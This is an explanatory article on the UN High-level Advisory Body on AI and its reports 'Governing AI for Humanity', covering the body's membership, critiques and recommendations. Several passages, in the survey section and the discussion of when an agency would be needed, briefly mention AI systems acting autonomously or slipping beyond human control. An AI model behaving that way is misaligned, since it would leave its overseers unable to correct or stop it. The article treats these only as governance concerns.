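# The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI and its report "Governing AI for Humanity"

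## What was the Advisory Body, and what did its interim report say?

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, to advise on the rules, standards and institutions countries might use to govern AI together. The group wrote two reports, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The interim report, published in December 2023, set out principles for governing AI and the functions international institutions would need to perform. The final report, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund. The group could not put its proposals into effect itself, because the UN's 193 Member States decide what the organisation adopts.

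### Origin and mandate

Guterres had announced the idea in June 2020, in the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. The original plan was to seat Member States and UN agencies alongside companies, universities and civil society groups, according to *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, an item from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The body that eventually met consisted of individuals serving in a personal capacity. It kept one aim from 2020, when officials asked the future body to address "the lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions" in *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN's summary of the plan.

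The UN called for nominations in August 2023, with a deadline of 31 August. In its call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN promised to judge candidates on "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute". In an open letter, Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), civil society groups objected to the short timeframe and the lack of information about how the UN would choose members. The second objection seems fair, because almost any expert would meet the published criteria.

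The UN's page about the body counts over 2,000 nominations, while a slide deck on the year's work, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures could be right if some people were nominated more than once. The body's planned size changed from the "up to 32 experts" given on an earlier UN page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

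An annex to the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), contains the body's terms of reference. They provided for 38 members and a member secretary, with a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. Guterres would choose them from Member States' nominees and from the public call, and he could extend the one-year term. The members had to submit a first report to him by the end of 2023, with a "high-level analysis of options", and a second by 31 August 2024, in which they could recommend "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". Guterres had spoken favourably of such an agency and had suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

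Other clauses in the same terms were in tension with this permission. They required the members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect" current UN structures, along with "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". An agency with real powers probably could not have respected all of those at once.

Donors paid for the work, and a small secretariat in the office of Guterres's envoy on technology supported it. The members thank 11 governments, the European Union, the international organisation of French-speaking countries and one philanthropic funder, the Omidyar Network Fund, in the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The list does not include any technology company, the United States or China, and it gives no amounts. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) objects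 that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". It was criticising a later UN expert group with some of the same funders, but the objection applies equally well here.

### The members and their employers

At the launch on 26 October 2023, Guterres complained that AI expertise was concentrated in "a handful of companies and countries" (UN, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). The 39 members he had picked came from 33 countries. When sorted by the UN's regional groups, the list in the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) has 14 people from the Western group (which includes Israel and New Zealand), 11 from Asia and the Pacific, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The other member was the technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

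The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Four others worked for technology companies: Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano held the same post at Sony, Natasha Crampton ran responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nazneen Rajani was a researcher at Hugging Face. The officials included the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, and Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin. Among the academics were the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nighat Dad, who runs Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, came from civil society.

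Guterres told reporters at Davos in January 2024, according to a UN transcript, that half the members came from the global North and half from the South, and that women outnumbered men by one. The North-South split depends on how members are assigned to countries. The UN seems to have used nationality, counting Manyika under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania and Crampton under New Zealand. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had an employee on the body, but none of the three members listed under the United States worked for a technology company.

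The role of those employees was an issue from the start. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, recounts a briefing on the eve of the launch at which a senior UN official was asked about conflicts of interest. The official answered that "impartiality will come about organically" once people with different interests sat at one table. The members also said they served in a personal capacity. At Davos, Kitano called their work "our independent view", separate from their organisations.

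Serving in a personal capacity is a weak safeguard when a member still works for a company that builds AI. The terms of reference had no rule on conflicts of interest, although the members wrote in the interim report that any global institution for AI should prevent them. Still, the report does not read like the work of a group serving the AI industry's interests. It rejects reliance on self-regulation and asks for binding norms that Member States enforce, which is more than most AI companies were asking for in 2023.

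Concern about industry influence continued after the Advisory Body's work ended. In 2025 the General Assembly created a successor of sorts, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. During the negotiations, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked Member States to exclude industry-backed people from the panel and only consult companies, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. Governments disagreed over the panel's independence from governments. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes its independence from large technology companies as much less contentious.

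### How the members worked

The members first met online on 27 October 2023. They met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, in Geneva from 11 to 13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Between these meetings they split into five working groups, on opportunities, risks, interoperability (making different countries' rules and systems fit together), norms and values, and international institutions. Manyika said at Davos that "by one count" they had held 400 meetings in just over two months. The UN AI Advisory Body's slides list a little over 40 working-group meetings for the same period, so the larger figure presumably includes every call between members.

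When a journalist at Davos asked what the members had disagreed about, Manyika said that those from the global South tended to be optimistic about AI and worried about being left out of it. Some members had wanted to concentrate on long-term risks and others on present ones, but he said that debate did not last long. The members also argued over how soon to propose particular institutions.

After the interim report came out on 21 December, the UN (2023) invited comments until 31 March 2024 and received more than 250 written submissions. *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, from the sustainable development institute IISD, attributes them to over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The members and their staff also surveyed experts on AI risks and held some 50 consultations, including in Silicon Valley, in Riyadh and at the Russian Internet Governance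 Forum. In addition, they ran "deep dives", meetings with specialists on a single subject. Sources usually count 18 of these, but an annex to the final report lists 19, including three on peace and security and others on children, gender, agriculture and faith.

Both reports rest on what the UN AI Advisory Body calls a "majority consensus". No member had to endorse every point, and the members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". This allowed people from Moscow, Beijing, Washington and OpenAI to put their names to one text, but it also means readers cannot tell which members objected to which points.

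### The interim report: five principles and seven functions

The interim report argues that there is a "global governance deficit". A few companies in a few countries hold most of the data, talent and compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI models), while the harms fall elsewhere. In many countries, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote, governance amounts to "self-policing" by those who build and use the systems. The body called a complete list of risks "a fool's errand" and instead sorted risks by who or what could be harmed: individuals, groups, societies, economies, ecosystems, and values and norms. It also counted "missed uses", the benefits that people forgo out of too much caution, as a danger.

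Five principles follow from this:

1. Governance should include everyone and work for everyone's benefit. Countries of any size must be able to take part, and groups that technology policy has shut out need active help to join.
2. Governments must govern AI in the public interest, which takes binding norms as well as voluntary ones.
3. AI governance should advance together with data governance. The members wanted privacy protection and also "data commons", pools of public data that many parties can use for problems such as climate change.
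4. Governance should be universal and networked, with companies, academics and civil society working alongside governments and existing institutions.
5. Its foundation should be the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 development targets that Member States set for 2030.

The members then described seven functions and ranked them by "institutional hardness". They never defined the term, but the ranking runs from studying AI to holding governments and companies to rules. They also split the functions into 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up.

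| Function, soft to hard | What it would involve | Models and starting points | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan the horizon and build scientific consensus | Expert assessments, perhaps every six months | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make countries' rules compatible and tie them to international norms | A global framework that the UN's members endorse | UNESCO, International Telecommunication Union | 6–24 months |
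| 3. Harmonise standards and risk management | Shared safety standards, and measures of AI's energy and water use | A network of national AI safety institutes | 12–24 months |
| 4. Ease development and use | Cross-border testing, liability rules and help for start-ups | Financial Action Task Force (money laundering), SWIFT (bank payments) | 12–24 months |
| 5. Pool talent, data and compute | Common datasets and computing power for the development goals | CERN, the European physics laboratory | 12–24 months |
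| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Incident reports, a joint response capacity and "off-switches" | IAEA, World Health Organization | Over 36 months |
| 7. Set norms and hold states to them | Treaties or softer agreements, with reporting and verification | Universal Periodic Review of human rights, World Trade Organization | 24 to over 36 months |

The Advisory Body's members thought a scientific assessment could be running within a year, but that enforcement, emergency response and verification were more than three years away.

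### Why functions came before institutions

Manyika described the approach as "form follows function" and told the reporters at Davos that the members could not simply "copy and paste" an existing organisation. They had looked at 11, from the IAEA to the bodies that run aviation safety and internet names, and concluded that none would do as a template, because AI has too many uses and involves too many kinds of actor.

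The other reason was a lack of time. Some members wanted to "put a marker down", fearing that nobody would care about a report without a concrete proposal. Marietje Schaake, a member from Stanford University, countered that six weeks of meetings gave no one the standing to announce how the world should govern AI. Guterres agreed, saying the report was meant to open a discussion. Still, the members wrote under the fourth principle that new coordinating and supervisory functions "should be entrusted to a new organizational structure", so they had already decided that existing institutions were not enough.

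### Criticism of the interim report

David Kaye, a law professor and former UN monitor on freedom of expression, wrote the most detailed early review. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Tech Policy Press), Kaye (2024) found many of the interim report's insights "exciting to read in a UN document". He liked its attention to concentrated power, the global South and harms that AI already causes, but complained that its principles were too general to govern with. The third principle, for instance, endorses both data privacy and access to data but gives no guidance to a regulator who has to choose between them.

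Kaye also doubted that interoperability would solve the problem of a few companies holding too much power. Compatible rules suit multinational companies, and a country might protect its people better with rules of its own. He was puzzled that the members had not considered competition law, the usual tool against concentrated corporate power. Although they had based their fifth principle on human rights law, they never mentioned the UN's human rights office.

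The generality may be partly due to how the members reached agreement. Ian Bremmer, a member who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, said at Davos that the principles were "the easiest thing to agree on", because the UN already had them. Principles that 39 people from 33 countries can accept in eight weeks are unlikely to settle hard cases. The body told critics that the text was a draft for consultation, and it did respond to some of Kaye's points. The final report gave the human rights office a part in the proposed policy dialogue, and defended interoperability as a way to stop countries competing to have the weakest rules. That defence at least gives harmonisation a public purpose, though it doesn't address market power.

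US diplomats raised a different objection in a confidential paper they circulated at the UN after the interim report. They called new UN mechanisms "premature" until someone had shown where existing UN agencies fell short (Lynch, 2024, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*). The interim report was weak on this point, because the UN ran none of the nine initiatives in its gap analysis, which included the EU's AI Act, China's rules for AI services and the G7's Hiroshima process.

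Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, was harsher. In *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, a July 2024 article for the Washington think tank CEPA, she called the consultations "seemingly perfunctory" and wrote that the members had ignored most if not all of the feedback. She gave no examples of ignored advice, and the changes after Kaye's review suggest that the members did not ignore all the feedback. But the dates partly support her. Lynch reports that on 25 March 2024 the members briefed governments on a list of proposed institutions, including a scientific panel, a global fund and an AI office in the UN. The call for written comments had six days left, and the first deep dive was four days away. The members had already met in Geneva and made about two dozen consultation stops, so they had heard from outsiders before they drew up the list. But most of the specialists invited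 to the deep dives joined after the plan had been outlined.

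## What did the final report find wrong, and why did it not propose an AI agency?

The final report, published on 19 September 2024, identified serious problems but proposed mild remedies. The members concluded that the world's arrangements for governing AI leave out most countries, are poorly coordinated and depend on goodwill. They declined to propose an international AI agency, although their terms of reference had allowed them to design one.

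### Three gaps

The interim report had already described a "global governance deficit", which the final report divided into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

To measure representation, the members took seven plurilateral initiatives, meaning agreements or forums that some countries from several regions join and that are not open to all by design. They then counted which of the 193 Member States had endorsed each one:

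- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit, in the United Kingdom (2023)
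- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul AI summit (2024)

Seven countries had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none.

| UN regional group | Member States | Had joined none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
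| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The first of those totals means very little. The seven countries are the G7, and no other country could have scored seven out of seven because one of the seven items was a G7 statement. The 118 is more informative, but it depends on what the members left out. They excluded regional agreements, gave countries no credit for belonging to the European Union or the African Union, and left out everything from the UN itself, including two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one of them unanimous, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. All of UNESCO's member states signed the recommendation, according to *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, from the United Nations University. Counting it would have reduced the 118 to almost zero.

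The UN texts' non-binding status does not justify excluding them, since most of the seven texts in the sample are not binding either. The count supports a narrower claim, that outside the UN a minority of governments were writing the international texts on AI. The members stated the exclusions openly, but others left them out when repeating the finding. ABC News reported that the 118 countries were "missing entirely" from any conversation. The World Economic Forum, which AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* quotes, wrote that they were not party to "any significant international AI governance initiative".

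The members gave two reasons to care about the gap. It is unfair, since AI will affect people whose governments had no say, and some rules only work if everyone accepts them. A ban on some kind of AI research, like the ban on human cloning, would fail if developers could move to a country that had never agreed to it. The members acknowledged that countries can still join several of the initiatives, but doubted that they would do so fast enough.

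The coordination gap lies partly between these initiatives. No global mechanism connects the organisations that write technical standards for AI, or the research and training programmes, and the members feared that regions would end up with incompatible rules. The UN has the same problem internally. Each agency works with its own kind of ministry (education and culture for UNESCO, telecommunications for the International Telecommunication Union), so none covers AI as a whole. A chart in the final report lists 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, such as human rights treaties and trade agreements, of which 23 are binding. It also lists 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Fragmentation was still a complaint two years later, when UN News (2026) reported that more than 40 governance frameworks and guidelines were inconsistent and that hardly anyone had tested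 whether they worked.

The implementation gap is the difference between what governments and companies promise and what they do. Many countries lack the people, computing power and money to act on what they sign, and companies' compliance with AI principles is mostly voluntary. To improve accountability, the report suggested peer pressure, learning between governments, and scrutiny by scientists and civil society. These measures seem weak, because the report had just identified voluntary compliance as part of the problem.

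### What the experts worried about

From 13 to 25 May 2024, the UN technology envoy's office polled experts on the members' behalf. It asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Of the 348 respondents, who came from 68 countries, seven in ten were concerned or very concerned overall. Respondents also rated their concern about 14 areas from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The table shows nine of these areas.

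| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| State use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
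| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried than those in it about 12 of the 14 areas. One of the largest differences was over unintended autonomous actions, which include people losing control of AI agents. That is a little surprising, because Manyika had described the members from the global South as the optimists about AI. African respondents were the most concerned overall, with an average of 4.26, and those from Asia and the Pacific were the least, with 3.79. Respondents from Africa (4.45) and Latin America (4.43) were much more concerned about AI in armed conflict than the Western group.

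The sample limits how far one can trust these numbers. The envoy's office built the invitation list from its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, including people from the deep dives, and then added experts whom early respondents recommended. The Advisory Body called the result a "strong, balanced global sample". Respondents were split almost evenly between nationals of the Western group (175) and everyone else (173), but the Western group has only 29 of the 193 Member States. Seventy-two respondents were American and 14 were Chinese. More than two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Eastern Europe had the lowest average on AI in armed conflict (3.69), but only 13 people from the region took part.

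A sample like this can show which worries were common among people the UN was already consulting, and that their opinions varied, but not what share of the world's AI experts held each view. Levels of concern are also not estimates of probability. Because of the 18-month horizon, someone who expected people to lose control of AI in 2035 could truthfully have ticked "not concerned".

The members also cited the survey as evidence that leaving regions out skews the agenda, but it supports this only weakly. The Western group and everyone else had the same four greatest worries, in a slightly different order, and differed by at most 0.35 points on any question. Men and women differed more, with women more concerned in all 14 areas and by 0.63 points on human rights violations. The argument from fairness does not depend on the survey, though, since countries could share the same worries and still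 be entitled to a say.

### Why the members did not propose an agency

The final report did not propose an AI agency mainly for political reasons. In the consultations, the members found little appetite among Member States for "an expensive new organization", and they wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Respondents to the interim report had also said that countries would have to take on treaty obligations before any institution could check their compliance.

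This removed most of the two hardest functions among the interim report's seven: monitoring and emergency response, and holding states to norms. Governments could still voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents and discuss norms, but no institution would investigate the incidents or enforce the norms. The members kept the softer functions, such as building scientific consensus, making rules compatible and pooling resources.

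Members gave other reasons after publication. Some wrote in Philstar's *Artificial intelligence rare bright spot global governance* (2024) that countries and cultures must first share an understanding of something as complex as AI before it can be governed. GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI* reports that Artigas told a panel at the UN that existing frameworks were enough for the group's goals. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the report's finding that no UN entity deals with AI comprehensively.

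Expert opinion had already been moving away from an agency. In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single institution had faded in less than a year, because AI raised too many kinds of problem, involved too many kinds of actor and had arrived at a bad time in geopolitics. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that one agency could not deal effectively with AI in so many policy areas, and that the UN should update the institutions it has. Supporters of an agency wanted something far stronger than the members could have agreed on. Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* calls for an "International Data-Based Systems Agency" with a say in whether AI products may go on the market. The US government would have been very unlikely to accept that, since its diplomats had called even modest new UN mechanisms premature.

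### Nuclear power, aviation and physics

Global Partners Digital and ECNL's *AI Global Governance* (2024) criticized the interim report for listing existing institutions as possible models without assessing how well they would work for AI. The final report attempts such an assessment.

The IAEA rests on a bargain in which countries get help with the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and in return accept safeguards against diverting it to weapons. The UN AI Advisory Body gave several reasons why this bargain would not work for AI. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, and states control much of the supply. AI is a loose term for many technologies, and private companies have some of the most powerful systems. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, while the members expected AI weapons to be cheap to build and easy to hide.

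These differences are real for AI in general, but smaller for the most advanced systems, which an agency would most need to watch. In a footnote, the members observed that a given AI system gets cheaper over time while the cost of the most advanced systems rises. They also pointed out that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country. Expensive hardware concentrated in a few places is at least somewhat like nuclear material. An agency for only the largest AI models would have been a better test of the analogy than an agency for all AI.

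The UN bodies for aviation and shipping deal with mature technologies whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, and every country already has regulators to apply their rules. General-purpose AI has none of these advantages. CERN pools money, talent and equipment, but the advisory body's members thought AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics.

The examples from finance fit the members' argument less well. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty behind it, yet countries review one another's compliance, and those that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The members praised it as a useful template. If they were right, reporting and peer review do not always have to wait for a treaty. But the members had criticised similar clubs in AI for leaving out most of the world. They may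 have had to choose between an effective institution started by a few powerful countries and an inclusive one that begins with little power, and they chose the second without quite saying so.

### When would an agency become necessary?

Gill, the technology envoy, told reporters at the launch that the report was "not saying that we would never need something like that", and that the members wanted the possibility studied, ABC News reported. The report suggests three developments that might justify an agency:

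- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the systems of 2024

The agency could then set safety standards and monitor systems that might threaten international peace or cause grave human rights abuses. It could investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Like the IAEA, it would also promote peaceful uses of AI.

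The members cited chemical weapons as a precedent for institutions that grow with the danger. States restricted these weapons in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, then agreed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, 94 years after the first Hague Convention. Yet on the next page the members warned that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that governments might respond "too late" if they waited for a threat to appear.

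These positions are hard to reconcile. The interim report had estimated that enforcement and verification would take more than three years to set up, and by the final report's own reasoning a treaty would have to come first. Governments would therefore need to recognise the danger several years ahead. The condition about uncontrollable systems leaves some room for this because the prospect of such systems is enough to meet it, but the condition about untraceable systems applies only after someone has deployed them. The final report sets no measurable threshold for any of the three conditions and leaves the decision to Member States. It also says that nobody understands AI well enough to fully control its outputs, so a strict reader could have argued that the first condition was already close to being met.

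The members' answer was a "watching brief", in which experts would keep assessing the science and governments would keep talking, so that nothing took the world by surprise. This was a sensible first step, and probably all that was available in 2024. But early warning helps only if someone can act on it, and UN News describes a further difficulty, the "evidence dilemma", in which the technology may have moved on by the time policymakers have enough reliable data to regulate it. The members could have recommended drafting a treaty or an agency's statute in advance, for states to adopt if a condition was met. That would have taken little work and shortened the delay, although some governments would surely have objected even to a draft. CFR's *The world is trying to govern AI. The UN wants in* points out that under the looser arrangements states later adopted, they could still open negotiations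 on a legal instrument, or decide that the new institutions are ineffective and shut down the UN's AI mandate.

### Timcke's critique

A week after the report came out, Scott Timcke, a researcher at the African think tank Research ICT Africa, published a more philosophical objection, *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* (Timcke, 2024). It starts from a problem that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and G. A. Cohen had discussed. Some sacrifices are so small that the rich cannot reasonably refuse them, and others are so large that the poor cannot reasonably demand them. When the gap between the two is wide, it is hard to see what agreement would be fair. Timcke thinks AI governance faces a version of this problem, in which every country is entitled to help shape AI but also has its own interests to protect.

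He approved of the attempt to replace a patchwork of rules that favours powerful countries and early starters. But he argued that talk of shared commitments draws attention away from the material side of AI: where the data centres are, whose laws apply to them and who controls them. He found that the final report gave less prominence to concentrated power and the technological gap between countries than the interim report had, and he saw no concerted effort to direct investment to the global South. He also wanted the members to name kinds of AI development that countries should discourage, and called it "a significant error" to set weapons aside.

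The report does address some of this. On weapons, the members wrote that AI should not make decisions to kill, and urged states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They also asked for clear red lines, including against systems that select and attack targets on their own. But none of this is among the seven recommendations, and the members wanted the UN's AI work to focus on civilian uses, so Timcke is right about the report's priorities, though not about what it says. On investment, the members proposed a global fund. Timcke mentions the fund but still sees no concerted effort, which is reasonable because the fund would depend on what donors chose to give.

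Cohen is most persuasive on control of infrastructure. The advisory body's members wrote that competition policy belongs to national and regional authorities, and that it would be unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even the richest struggle to obtain. They proposed "a floor under the AI divide" instead. In Cohen's terms, this asks the rich for a modest sacrifice they cannot reasonably refuse, and it would not change who owns the data centres.

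### Too timid or too ambitious?

Global Partners Digital, the civil society organisation that had objected to the nomination process, thought the members had become too cautious. *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), its paper on the report, describes the result as closer to a "plug-in" than to the ambitious intervention that the interim report had promised. The members had first asked what functions the world needed, but they ended up filling gaps in existing arrangements. The organisation wanted institutions to monitor risks and harmonise standards before anyone worked on widening access to AI. During the consultations, some respondents had also asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

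GZERO Media reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called the report's completion a "minor miracle" but sees loss of control as the biggest challenge in governing AI. The report's proposals would provide studies, discussion and advice on that problem, but would not give anyone the authority to stop a dangerous system.

Other critics thought even the softer institutions went too far. In February 2024, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Should the UN govern global AI?* that any global approach must be distributed and gradual. When a draft of the final report leaked in August, Kerry (2024) responded in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*. He credited the growing networks of governments and experts with unprecedented cooperation, and advised the UN to concentrate on access to AI and on building countries' capacity instead of building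 a "superstructure" over those networks. This would help poorer countries, but it would not give them a part in the networks where others write the rules.

Alexander, the former US official who had dismissed the consultations, wrote that the UN's headquarters was unfit to lead on digital policy, and that decisions should not move from open forums to "Guterres' closed New York doors". Global Partners Digital similarly feared that outsiders might have less influence if most of the new functions were put in one office, probably in New York. The objection is stronger because it came both from people who wanted the UN to do less and from people who wanted it to do more.

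The UN AI Advisory Body answered the charge of overreach by presenting the UN as a connector that would lead in some areas and "step aside" in others. Its members admitted to those who wanted more that they had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and said they had "resolved to do both". The report is ambitious mostly in its diagnosis, while its recommendations largely keep to what seemed feasible.

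## What would each of the seven recommendations do?

The members designed the seven recommendations to work as one system. A scientific panel would assess AI every year, and its findings would shape the agenda of a policy dialogue among governments and inform a standards exchange and a network of training centres. A global fund would pay for much of the network's work, a data framework would make it easier to share training data, and a small AI office at the UN would support the rest. None of the seven would have any power over a government or a company, and each would depend on voluntary participation or donations.

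### The scientific panel

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a panel of 30 to 50 volunteer experts to give policymakers an impartial source of information about AI. Companies now do much of the basic research, partly because the computing power costs so much, and policymakers struggle to separate real advances from hype. The panel would have a mandate of three to five years, which the Secretary-General could extend. Governments could nominate candidates and experts could nominate themselves, much as they had for the Advisory Body.

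The panel would publish an annual report on what AI can do, its risks, and where scientists agree or need more research. It would also write quarterly digests on uses of AI for the SDGs and extra reports when new risks appeared. It would mostly summarise other people's research. The members gave it the early task of coordinating work on defining degrees of openness in AI models, because some companies call a model "open" after disclosing very little about it.

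Many of the doubts about the panel concerned speed. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports usually take five to seven years. Representatives of 195 governments approve each summary line by line, which is slow but helps explain why governments accept the findings. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), written after a workshop in July 2024, recommended two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved, and independent scientists outside the UN would write an annual report on the most advanced systems. The paper warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the material on risks and still fail to win political backing.

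That is close to what the members proposed. Their panel would cover all of AI, publish every year and reach its conclusions independently of governments. An annual report would in principle deal with the problem of speed, but volunteers would have to write it. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls a yearly assessment a "monumental" task and mentions a database that already lists 1,600 AI risks.

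Kerry, responding to the leaked draft, doubted the IPCC comparison for a different reason. Climate scientists can draw on a vast stock of observations, while only a small group of experts can see most of the data about AI. This seems the harder problem, because a panel can't summarise test results it has never seen. The members hoped that the UN could offer researchers a trusted "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas, but they gave the panel no right to demand anything from a company. Their plan also lacks the trusted intermediaries that Pouget and colleagues suggested, which would collect companies' data and remove sensitive details before publication.

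The panel would also overlap with existing work. The UK government had already commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In its comments on the interim report, the OECD (2024) listed relevant work of its own under each of the 15 tasks the members had set out. That work included a database of over 1,000 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions and an expert group that scans for future risks.

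The members answered that the panel should work with these efforts and build on them. The OECD had offered to let a UN official join its expert group, and within days of the final report, it and the UN agreed to collaborate on regular assessments of AI's risks and opportunities (OECD, 2024). The safety report also continued, and in February 2026 Bengio and others discussed what had changed since the 2025 edition (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). Some duplication is probably worthwhile, since a government that distrusts one report may accept the other.

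### The policy dialogue

Countries were already discussing AI at summits, but different groups of countries endorsed each summit's statement. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministerial statement at Seoul in May 2024, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted a permanent forum that would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each session and hear from companies and civil society in the other. One meeting a year might focus on opportunities and the other on risks.

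The members suggested some difficult subjects for the forum and its workshops, such as whether to limit the open release of the most advanced models and how competition law might address the power of technology companies. A footnote also mentions a possible ban on developing AI systems that people cannot contain or control. The forum could discuss these subjects but not make decisions about them.

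Kerry thought the draft's version of the forum sounded too much like a body for setting global rules, and argued that smaller groups of like-minded countries move faster. He is probably right about speed. But the members wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI would be "impossible and undesirable", and they gave the forum no power to bind anyone, so it seems more likely to achieve too little than to overreach.

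Governments would also use the dialogue to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. This is the closest any of the recommendations comes to an emergency function, but it is weak. Few governments will want to tell the other 192 that their agencies could not cope, and with meetings every six months, the information would usually come too late for others to help. These accounts could still help countries prepare for the next incident. The report sets no deadline for sharing them, no common format and no rules on confidentiality.

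The OECD already ran a public monitor of AI incidents and was developing a common framework for reporting them. It had offered to work with the UN on a second version of the monitor. That would have been a better starting point, because the OECD documents incidents itself and doesn't have to wait for governments to disclose them.

### The standards exchange

The UN AI Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by the middle of 2024, up from three in 2018. Most addressed specific technical questions, and the standards bodies had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Few agreed standards covered AI's energy use. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

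The AI standards exchange would bring together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and representatives of the scientific panel. They would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate the quality of the standards, and look for gaps. The exchange would not write standards itself. The advisory body suggested starting with a summit led by the International Telecommunication Union and the other main standards bodies.

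Kerry objected that the exchange would judge the work of standards bodies as well as collect it. The OECD also wanted those bodies to keep a key role in a process led by industry. But a register without any evaluation would not help a small company decide which of 117 documents to follow. A more serious limit is that the exchange could not make anyone withdraw a poor standard or settle a conflict between two standards. The members expected safety standards to matter more later, as a possible basis for checks by an international agency if governments created one.

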